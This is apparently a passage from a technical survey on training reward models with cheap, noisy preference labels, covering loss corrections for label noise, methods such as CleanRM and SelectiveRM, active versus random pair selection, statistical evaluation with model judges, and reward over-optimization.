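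PrefVLM compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that fit well, and flips those that fit very badly. For a hard label, it measures the mismatch as −log of the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. It flips the label only if this value exceeds 3 · log 10, which means a probability below one in a thousand. People label a random sample of the pairs in between, and their answers train both the reward model and a small added part of the vision-language model.

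On five tasks, such as opening a door or closing a drawer, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched an established method, PEBBLE, with 2,000. For two related tasks, the researchers reused a vision-language model they had already adapted, and 500 labels were enough. Filtering the vision-language model's labels without any human answers failed, as it did in RLTHF. The model was too unreliable, and a reward model trained on its labels could not separate the reliable ones from the unreliable ones.

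A version that chose pairs for human labelling at random did worse than the full method but better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels. This version also left out the filter that removes or flips bad labels, so the full method's advantage over it could come from the choice of pairs or from cleaner machine labels. The Microsoft comparison has the same ambiguity.

### Human labels as examples for model judges

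Expert labels can also guide the labelling of pairs that no expert reads. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The real number may be much lower, because a team of fewer than 20 produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

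The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the team tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and retrieved similar unverified pairs, taking more where the model did worse. If the model gave the better response a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. If p was higher, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95.

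A group of language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One filter kept a pair if its existing label agreed with the best reward model so far and sent the others to the language models. Another used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had flipped.

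To measure what people contributed, the team ran the same rounds without human guidance. The figures are average scores across several reward-model benchmarks, and they come from an earlier version of the data that had 16 million pairs.

| Data used after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 |
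| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with flipped labels | 83.0 |

Human labels helped more when annotators checked the responses carefully. In a separate test, the reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators looked only at the conversation and the two responses. It rose to 72.1 when they also had model-written guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain more by giving experts better tools than by refining the choice of pairs.

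Annotators gave priority to objective questions with little controversy rather than to the most uncertain pairs, and discarded pairs when they could not tell which response was better. This avoids paying for labels on pairs with no clear winner, but it also removes many questions on which people differ. The benchmarks, as the researchers point out, contain mostly clear preferences too, so high scores do not show how the reward models handle contested questions. The researchers did not compare their error-driven retrieval with random retrieval of the same number of pairs.

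### Tests against random choice

Two studies from 2026 do compare selection rules with random choice at an equal number of labels, though the labels come from models.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active and random selection of pairs when training policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses. The active method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs among those with the largest difference in DPO reward. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of policy, task and judge. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points.

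Active selection sometimes prevented a policy from collapsing. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random choice lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, mainly because some runs failed badly. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. But the pattern reversed for a Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, where accuracy fell 9 points with active selection and rose 1 point with random choice. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle on one GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The extra time would be worthwhile if it reduced the number of expert labels needed, but it didn't in these experiments.

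*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gave each rule far more to choose from, with responses from 30 open models to every UltraFeedback prompt. A set of small reward models estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a rule then chose two responses for a language-model judge to label. The researchers used each finished dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model. Differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models may be due to chance.

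| How the rule picks two responses | Responses judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses against one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probable winners (Double Thompson Sampling) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable winner against its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
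| Probable best against probable worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best against worst after judging all responses | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B's response preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced worse policies than choosing at random. Rules that select for good responses also did badly, because they often paired two strong answers of similar quality. Pairs with a large predicted quality gap worked best, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Random choice did much better for reward models, and the uncertainty rule matched it. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality gaps for reward models.

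The method of Oh and colleagues also favours large gaps, but it was much less successful. One likely reason is that all its responses came from a single policy, so few pairs differed much in quality, whereas the 30 models included both weak and strong ones. However, generating 30 responses per prompt is expensive, so the 30-model approach saves money only when labels cost more than responses.

Labelling pairs with a large quality gap is a poor use of an expert's time. If a reward model correctly predicts that one response will win 95% of the time, the expert will usually pick that response. The Qwen3 rule used no labels, only the assumption that the larger model writes the better response. It produced the best policy in the table, but the same data produced by far the worst reward model. A developer using DPO may therefore do best to build clear pairs, have a cheap judge label them, and save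 experts for unfamiliar pairs on which a second expert would probably agree. Neither study tested this division of labour with human experts.

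## Training on labels known to contain errors

Expert checks cover only some pairs, so most weakly labelled datasets still contain errors when training starts. The developer can drop suspect pairs, soften every label, use a loss that tolerates errors, or correct the loss with an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Dropping pairs works best when the errors are concentrated in pairs that look suspect, as in the filtering tests of Gao and colleagues. The other three options keep all the data but change what the model learns from it.

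### Softened, corrected and symmetric losses

Suppose random errors flip a share e of the labels. Let d be the DPO reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, so the ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(d). A softened loss treats each label as right with probability 1 − e:

softened loss = −(1 − e) · log σ(d) − e · log σ(−d)

A corrected loss subtracts the term for the opposite label instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

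corrected loss = [−(1 − e) · log σ(d) + e · log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, the softened loss is lowest at d = 1.39, so training stops widening the gap there. The corrected loss, which is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label, keeps falling as d grows.

The two losses also lead the model to learn different preferences on average. Random flips at rate e multiply the majority's lead over one half by 1 − 2e. Softening multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e again, while correction divides it by 1 − 2e, which restores the original lead. The table shows the result for many similar pairs when careful labellers choose response A 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped.

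| Training | Learned probability of A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Ordinary loss, noisy labels | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Softened loss, noisy labels | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Corrected loss, noisy labels | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Softening therefore limits how far one wrong label can push the scores, but doesn't undo the flips. Correction undoes them as long as the model has to fit many similar pairs at once. A model that can memorise individual pairs will keep lowering the corrected loss on wrong labels too, so correction makes training for too long riskier.

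Softening made little difference in a recent comparison of reward models. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested it on two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, using 40,000 or 400,000 training pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs changed by at most 0.6 points in the four tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.4 points in one test and rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the others. None of these tests added noise to the labels.

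A third kind of loss needs no estimate of e. Suppose the loss is σ(−d), which falls from 1 to 0 as the labelled winner pulls ahead. The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to 1, so the average loss under random flips is

(1 − e) · σ(−d) + e · σ(d) = (1 − 2e) · σ(−d) + e

Flips shrink this loss and add a constant, but don't change which scores minimise it. KTO's loss has the same symmetry when its weights for good and bad examples are equal, which helps explain why Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it for noisy feedback. But a model trained with a symmetric loss learns only which response the majority prefers, not how large the majority is.

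### Correcting for two noise rates

Cheap labels often go wrong more in one direction than in the other. Suppose a source marks a truly good response as bad with probability μ, and a truly bad response as good with probability ν. Let G be the loss for treating a response as good, and B the loss for treating it as bad. The developer wants corrected losses, G′ for an observed "good" and B′ for an observed "bad", that equal the clean loss on average:

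(1 − μ) · G′ + μ · B′ = G, for a truly good response

ν · G′ + (1 − ν) · B′ = B, for a truly bad response

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, removes B′. The factor left on G′ is (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, or 1 − μ − ν. Solving for B′ in the same way gives

G′ = [(1 − ν) · G − μ · B] / (1 − μ − ν)

B′ = [(1 − μ) · B − ν · G] / (1 − μ − ν)

If the source marks 30% of good responses as bad and 10% of bad ones as good, an observed "good" costs 1.5G − 0.5B and an observed "bad" costs 1.17B − 0.17G. A truly good response gets the first cost 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time:

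0.7 × (1.5G − 0.5B) + 0.3 × (1.17B − 0.17G) = G

For a truly bad response, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is B.

The correction amounts to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.5 and −0.17. Neither number can be a probability, but the new labels average 1 over truly good responses and 0 over truly bad ones.

The same formulas work for pairs. Suppose a judge wrongly picks the longer response in 30% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, and wrongly picks the shorter response in 10% of the others. If 1 means that the longer response is better, the corrected labels are 1.17 for a vote for the longer response and −0.5 for a vote for the shorter one. Votes for the shorter response therefore count for more, since they go against the judge's bias. This correction can remove a systematic error, but only if the developer already knows the pattern and both error rates.

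The corrected losses are right on average but noisier than ordinary ones. The difference between G′ and B′ is (G − B) / (1 − μ − ν), so a response's loss depends more on which label it happened to receive. The variance from label errors grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − μ − ν)², which is 2.8 when μ + ν is 0.4, 25 when it is 0.8, and 2,500 when it is 0.98. When μ + ν is 1, truly good and truly bad responses are equally likely to be marked good, so the labels carry no information. When μ and ν are equal, the factor is the reciprocal of the (1 − 2e)² in the exchange rate for close pairs.

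User reactions come close to this limit. In the earlier chatbot example, users clicked thumbs-up on 5% of good answers and on no bad ones. If the developer treats every answer without a thumbs-up as bad, μ is 0.95 and ν is zero. Each thumbs-up then gets a corrected label of 20, so a few accidental clicks would do serious damage.

Overestimating the error rates is also risky. In the 90:10 example, randomly flipping 20% of the careful labellers' choices leaves A with 74% of the labels. If the developer assumes 30% were flipped, the corrected labels average (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so training pushes the scores apart without limit.

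### Why noisy labels do not reveal their own error rates

Suppose a source marks 60% of answers to a certain kind of medical question as good. If p is the share that are truly good, the share marked good is

(1 − μ − ν) · p + ν = 0.6

If a source labels 60% of answers as good, that gives one equation with three unknowns: the true share of good answers and the source's error rates on good and bad answers. The labels could be perfect and 60% of the answers good. All of the answers could be good, with the source mislabeling 40% of them. Or about 83% could be good, with the source mislabeling 30% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. All three cases produce the same share of "good" labels, so collecting more labels from the source would not distinguish between them.

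If the same two error rates apply to every response, extra assumptions make it possible to work them out from the labels. Suppose some kinds of response are certainly good. The share of these marked good is 1 − μ, where μ is the rate at which good responses are marked bad, and this is the highest share for any kind of response in the dataset. Likewise, if some kinds are certainly bad, the lowest share marked good is ν, the rate at which bad responses are marked good. This method fails when the rates vary across responses, because the error rate on obviously good answers about recipes is weak evidence of the rate on medical answers.

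A small clean set provides the missing information, most directly when experts relabel responses that already have weak labels. If experts judge 100 medical answers to be good and the weak source had marked 30 of them as bad, μ is about 30% for good medical answers, plus or minus 9 percentage points.

Clean labels are less useful when they cover different responses from the weak labels. They can be used to estimate p, the share of good responses, but that still leaves one equation for two unknown error rates. If experts label half of their sample good and the weak source labels half of its sample good, the weak labels could be perfect, or both error rates could be 30%. A developer who plans to correct the loss should therefore have experts label responses that the weak source has already labelled.

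### Estimating a rate for each response

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error rates for every response. Their method, from October 2026, starts with a small clean set and a large noisy one:

1. A network takes a prompt with one response and predicts μ and ν for it.
2. The method uses these rates to turn each noisy label into a corrected one, such as the 1.5 and −0.17 above.
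3. It compares the corrected examples with the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection to another. Matching two examples costs more when their labels differ and when their texts have different meanings, as measured by a language model's internal representations.
4. Training adjusts the rate network to lower the total cost.
5. A reward model then trains on the noisy labels with the two-rate corrected loss.

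The last step is mathematically sound because, with the true rates, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. The case for the estimated rates is weaker, because the proof that they approach the true ones assumes that the matching recovers the right average label separately for truly good and truly bad responses, and the noisy data do not show which responses are which.

Another problem is that if the matching cost were a plain squared distance between labels, minimizing it would always set both estimated rates to zero. This is because correction never moves a label towards its opposite. A corrected "good" label is always at least 1, and a corrected "bad" label is always at most 0. CleanRM rescales the costs within each batch, which changes this calculation, so the evidence for the estimated rates has to come from experiments.

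The researchers used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the last of which rates how harmful responses are. They turned the ratings into good-or-bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and introduced errors into the rest. The table gives R-squared on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average label. TrainRef, the best earlier method, also uses the clean training labels. SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport method from the paper in which Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in public datasets, uses no clean labels.

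| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM has the highest R-squared on every dataset, but not the lowest average absolute error. On HelpSteer its absolute error was 0.163, while one earlier method reached 0.076. The reported figures imply that about 90% of the HelpSteer test labels fall in one class, so always predicting that class would give an error of about 0.10. The two metrics can rank methods differently because R-squared favours accurate probabilities, while absolute error favours extreme ones. Neither metric measures how often a reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt, which is what matters most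 in RLHF.

The drop from 0.343 to 0.100 on HelpSteer is the main evidence for estimating a rate for each response. But the version with one global rate also forced μ and ν to be equal, which could matter a lot on such an unbalanced dataset. A test with separate global rates for μ and ν would distinguish the two effects.

The corrected loss also affected the results. The researchers tried an older alternative, forward correction, which keeps the ordinary loss but converts the model's prediction of the true label into a prediction of the noisy label. With the same estimated rates, R-squared on HelpSteer was 0.232.

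The study does not report results for a reward model trained on the 5% of clean labels alone, or for one trained only on clean labels at full scale. The researchers had all the clean labels, so they could easily have run both tests. Without those results, the share of the gap between the two models that was recovered is unknown.

### Simulated errors and single responses

The errors in these experiments were artificial. The researchers trained a reward model on the clean labels, then flipped each label with a probability that depended on this model's prediction for the response. A reward model can therefore compute the error rates from the text, which is what CleanRM's rate network has to learn to do. Real errors may depend on things the text does not show, such as a tired labeller or a misleading instruction.

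The "clean" labels also have limits, because GPT-4 produced those in UltraFeedback. Some of what the method counts as noise may be real disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Both are reasonable, yet the paper treats a preference for sympathy as a possible error.

CleanRM is also limited to single responses, and the researchers list pairs as future work. The corrected loss extends easily to pairs, as the example of the length-biased judge showed. Estimating the error rates is harder, because the rate for a pair depends on how the two responses compare. The existing version is better suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, though the researchers did not test it on real user reactions.

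The policy results are encouraging but measure only safety. The researchers trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to train two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged the policies' answers to harmful requests, many of them written to get around safety training. A higher score means that more of the answers were safe.

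| Policy | Test | Ordinary reward model | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT (toxicity) | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFT (toxicity) | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

CleanRM came first in all six comparisons. However, the judge was instructed to count any refusal as safe, and none of the tests measured helpfulness. A policy that refused every request would get a perfect score, so some of the gain could come from refusing too much.

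### What the starting model had already learned

In the main experiments, every method started from FsfairX, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. If FsfairX had already learned from clean labels in the test datasets, the 5% clean set would not be the only source of clean information.

The CleanRM paper gives *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) as the source of FsfairX. *RLHF Workflow* describes a reward model trained on ten public datasets, including 37,131 pairs from HelpSteer, 340,025 from UltraFeedback and 26,874 from an early version of PKU-SafeRLHF. The model scored 99.4 and 65.1 on RewardBench's two chat categories.

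The model card of FsfairX (2024) does not list the training data, but it names the same base model and reports scores of 99.44 and 65.13 in those categories. Its safety and reasoning scores differ from the paper's by one to two points, so the released version may not be exactly the one in the paper. According to the card, the model's licence derives from PKU-SafeRLHF.

FsfairX had probably also trained on most of the prompts that CleanRM used for testing, because its training mixture covers 63,591 of the about 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback.

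All the methods shared this advantage, so the comparison between them is still useful, but it is weak evidence that clean labels for 5% of the training data would be enough for a new task. On UltraFeedback with 20% noise, CleanRM's R-squared stayed above 0.47 even with only a fifth of its clean labels, or about 1% of the training data. A starting model that already separated good responses from bad ones would help explain why it needed so few.

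A better test replaced FsfairX with four general-purpose Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CleanRM raised R-squared by 0.11 to 0.15 over ordinary training, close to the 0.15 gain with FsfairX. Its lead over TrainRef shrank from 0.032 to between 0.010 and 0.017. The benefit of handling noise therefore doesn't depend on FsfairX, but CleanRM's advantage over the best earlier method is small without it. The researchers did not repeat this test on HelpSteer, where CleanRM's lead had been largest.

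### Two methods without clean labels

SelectiveRM drops suspect labels during training. It uses optimal transport to match the observed labels to the reward model's current predictions, with a mismatch penalty that again depends on labels and meaning. It matches only part of the data. Suppose four similar answers all have high predicted scores, but one is labeled "bad". Matching that label carries a high penalty, so if the method has to match only three quarters of the data, it leaves the label out of that training step.

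Letting the method leave out some labels, instead of matching all of them, raised R-squared on HelpSteer from 0.259 to 0.308, compared with 0.087 for ordinary training. These figures come from the original paper, which simulated the noise differently. The best share of labels to keep was about one minus the noise rate, so the developer needs at least a rough estimate of that rate, which expert labels on a random sample can provide.

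Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM assumes correct labels are more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones. A systematic bias can break this assumption, just as it can mislead RLTHF's ranking. SelectiveRM may then drop the few correct labels that go against the bias. Its original experiments also used FsfairX, so they have the same overlap problem as CleanRM.

Duan and colleagues take a different approach and work directly with pairs. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model keeps every label but limits what the reward model can learn from it. The score is a sum over many learned features:

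r(x, y) = sum over k of θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ

Here θₖ measures how strongly feature k is present in a response, and Φₖ is the feature's weight across the whole dataset. Neither can be negative, and training favours values near zero, so only a few features affect each score. One feature in the trained model responded to refusals of unsafe requests. The model learns a range of plausible values for each θ and Φ instead of a single number. A chance pattern in a few wrong labels should get little weight, because it doesn't improve predictions enough to justify an extra feature.

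Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs and added label noise at rates from 10% to 40%. At 40% noise, their method improved on ordinary training by up to 16.7% and did about as well as ordinary training did at 10% to 20% noise. They did not compare it with a softened or corrected loss. Without added noise, their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%. A much stronger 8-billion-parameter reward model improved only from 93.1% to 93.6%.

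The method also reduced length bias without explicitly targeting it. On test pairs with deliberately longer rejected responses, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

The policy results are less clear. The researchers report that training with their reward model raised a Llama 3 policy's average over eight benchmarks from 55.68% to 62.25%. But the eight starting scores they list average 62.08%, so the gain is only 0.2 points. Policies trained with four of the five competing reward models averaged higher. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the listed scores give a gain of 7.5 points instead of the reported 12.15, and about two thirds of the 7.5 points come from one trivia test. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of responses, two human experts preferred the trained Llama 3.1 policy 51% of the time and the original model 31% of the time. This shows an improvement over no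 preference training, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

No study has compared SelectiveRM and the Bayesian model on the same data. The Bayesian model is easier to use for RLHF because it accepts preference pairs and doesn't need a noise rate. Neither method can distinguish a consistent bias from a real preference using noisy labels alone. For example, weakening the link between length and score is an improvement if the longer responses are worse, but a mistake if users want more detail.

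## Testing whether the cheaper labels did the job

Noisy labels cannot expose their own bias, so a developer who wants to know whether cheap labels worked needs some clean ones. A full test has five steps:

1. Before writing any rule or prompt, set aside pairs for testing and have several trusted people label each one.
2. Train the same model on the cheap labels and on three alternatives: the small clean set alone, extra expert labels bought with the same money, and expert labels on every pair.
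3. Compare the reward models on the test pairs, category by category.
4. Train a policy with each reward model, and have people judge a sample of its responses at several points during training.
5. Look for known signs of failure, such as answers that keep getting longer.

Most of the studies described so far left out at least one of the alternatives in step 2, so the share of the gap recovered was often unknown.

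### Setting aside the test pairs

Errors in the test labels make good and bad reward models look more alike. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy a will score

measured accuracy = ½ + (1 − 2e)(a − ½)

By the rough estimate given earlier, a single InstructGPT labeller was wrong on about 16% of pairs. If test labels had that error rate, reward models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 77.2% and 70.4%, shrinking the measured gap from ten points to 6.8. If three such labellers make independent errors, their majority vote is wrong on only 7% of pairs, and the measured gap is 8.6 points.

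When labellers disagree on questions of value, the developer should record the split and check whether the reward model reproduces it. If people divide 60:40 on a pair, the model should predict a probability of about 0.6 for the majority's choice. Dropping the divided pairs would make the test easier than the cases the policy will face in use.

The developer must not use the test pairs to write rules, choose a judge's prompt or set thresholds. Suppose nine reward models are equally good, and chance moves each score independently by a typical 2.2 points. On average, the best of the nine will score about 3.3 points above its true accuracy. The developer should make such choices on separate validation pairs and use the test set once, at the end. The training data should not include prompts from the test set, even with different responses.

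Small details of a judge's prompt can greatly change a result. In an experiment from *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judge saw a few solved examples and then decided whether answers to questions were correct. When the examples leaned towards "yes", measured accuracy on the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, far above what people would have accepted. An equal lean towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four random draws of them, and checking the judge against people on every new kind of data.

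### How many pairs the test needs

For a reward model with accuracy a on n test pairs,

95% margin = 1.96 · √(a(1 − a) / n)

The MT-Bench experiment had 386 test pairs, so an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A margin of 2 points would take 1,800 pairs, and a margin of 1 point would take 7,200.

The weak labels raised the MT-Bench score by seven points. If F1 behaves like accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two models tested on separate samples of this size is about six points. The gain is barely larger than that, and the margin doesn't account for picking the best of several mixtures. Hauptvogel and colleagues attribute the spikes in their MT-Bench results partly to the small test set.

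Testing both models on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share s of the pairs, the margin of error on a small difference is about 1.96 · √(s/n). When s is 20%, about 3,900 pairs are enough to detect a true difference of two points 80% of the time. With separate samples, each model would need about 7,400 pairs. The developer should therefore save every model's choice on every pair as well as the totals.

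None of these margins accounts for random variation between training runs. Changing the random seed can produce a different reward model, so each comparison needs several runs.

### Comparisons at equal cost

| Labels used for training | What the comparison with cheap labels shows |
|---|---|
| Small clean set alone | Whether the cheap labels helped at all |
| Small clean set, plus random expert labels for the same money | Whether the money was well spent |
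| Expert labels on every pair | How much accuracy the cheap labels still leave to gain |

The equal-cost comparison has to include setup costs. Suppose a team has 1,000 clean human labels and pays a model judge one cent each for 19,000 more, or $190. An engineer also spends 20 hours on the prompt at $100 an hour. The total of $2,190 would buy about 1,680 more human labels at $1.30 each, so the model trained with the cheap labels has to beat one trained on 2,680 clean labels. A team that reuses the prompt on ten datasets can divide the engineer's cost among them.

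A method that chooses which pairs to label also needs to be compared with random selection using the same number of labels. Xu and colleagues made this comparison when they sent unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge, but the number of calls in their policy runs matched only roughly (21,363 for the selection rule and 20,474 for random selection).

The team wants to avoid the cost of having experts label every pair. One way to do this is to run all the comparisons on a few thousand pairs before labelling the rest. The expert labels must be ones that people actually gave, unlike the altered labels in the RLTHF experiments.

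### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

Comparing policies takes thousands of judgements, and using a model judge to make them brings back the biases that the test is meant to find. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many machine judgements with a few human ones. The developer uses the human labels to measure the machine's average error, then subtracts it.

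Suppose a model judge reports that the new policy wins 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On 400 further comparisons, which people also judge, the judge reports 60% and the people 54%. The judge overstates the win rate by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is

62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%

The result is higher than the 54% from people because the 400 comparisons were slightly unfavourable to the new policy. The judge gave the policy 60% on those comparisons and 62% on the large set.

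The standard error depends mainly on how often the judge and the people differ. Let p be the judge's win rate on the N machine-only cases, d the share of the n shared cases on which judge and people disagree, and b the difference between their two win rates. Then

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for yes-or-no labels. If judge and people differ on 8% of the 400 cases, the result is

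√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + (0.08 − 0.06²) / 400 ) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. The human labels alone have a standard error of 2.5 points.

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 61% to 63% |
| People alone | 54% | 49% to 59% |
| Corrected | 56% | 53% to 59% |

The judge alone gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. The interval from the human labels alone includes 50%, so it cannot show that the new policy is better. The corrected estimate can show this, and it is as precise as an estimate from about 1,160 human labels without a judge.

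If the judge and people differ on 25% of the cases, the standard error is 2.5 points, the same as without the judge. Current judges fall between these two cases, matching about 80% to 85% of clear human choices on MT-Bench. With disagreement of 15% to 20%, 400 human labels plus the judge would give the same precision as 480 to 640 human labels alone, which is a modest saving.

With a still worse judge, as *PPI++* (2023) points out, the interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. The method in that paper avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

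estimate = people's rate + λ · (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the shared set)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. At 25% disagreement the best weight is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.2. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the judge is biased.

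A tuned weight is guaranteed to do no harm only in large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, the corrected tests controlled their false-alarm rate even with several judge biases at once.

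The 400 shared cases must be a random sample of the same prompts and the same policy's responses, and they must not have been used to tune the judge. Each new policy needs its own sample. A judge that scores confident answers too highly will overrate a policy more once training has made its responses sound more confident, so a correction measured before training would be too small.

### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

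Test pairs contain ordinary responses, but policy training searches for responses with high scores. It therefore favours both good responses and those the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Such a model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If s is how far a response scores above average, its expected true quality above average is

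s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

so only half of every point gained in score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe the mildest form of the problem, in which quality lags behind the score but never falls. In their experiments it did fall. Real reward models must therefore make larger errors on some unusual responses, which training then finds. Over-optimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality drops.

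They measured it at OpenAI with a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. One method was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

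true reward = D(α − βD)

for constants α and β that depend on the reward model. It peaks at D = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

More training data gave a higher true reward and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help. That threshold probably does not apply to other models and tasks, since DeBERTa reached an F1 of 71 on MT-Bench with 898 labels.

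### How the number and quality of labels matter

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what a given number of labels can achieve. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that any one response suits a prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of k normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log k) above the average. Keeping the policy within a KL divergence of K sets a second limit, and together they give

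gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

If σ is 1 and p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons cap the gain at 3.26 and 100,000 cap it at 3.90. Ten times as many labels raise the cap by only about a fifth, which is a reason not to expect too much from collecting more cheap labels. The formula also suggests that the distance the policy is allowed to move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

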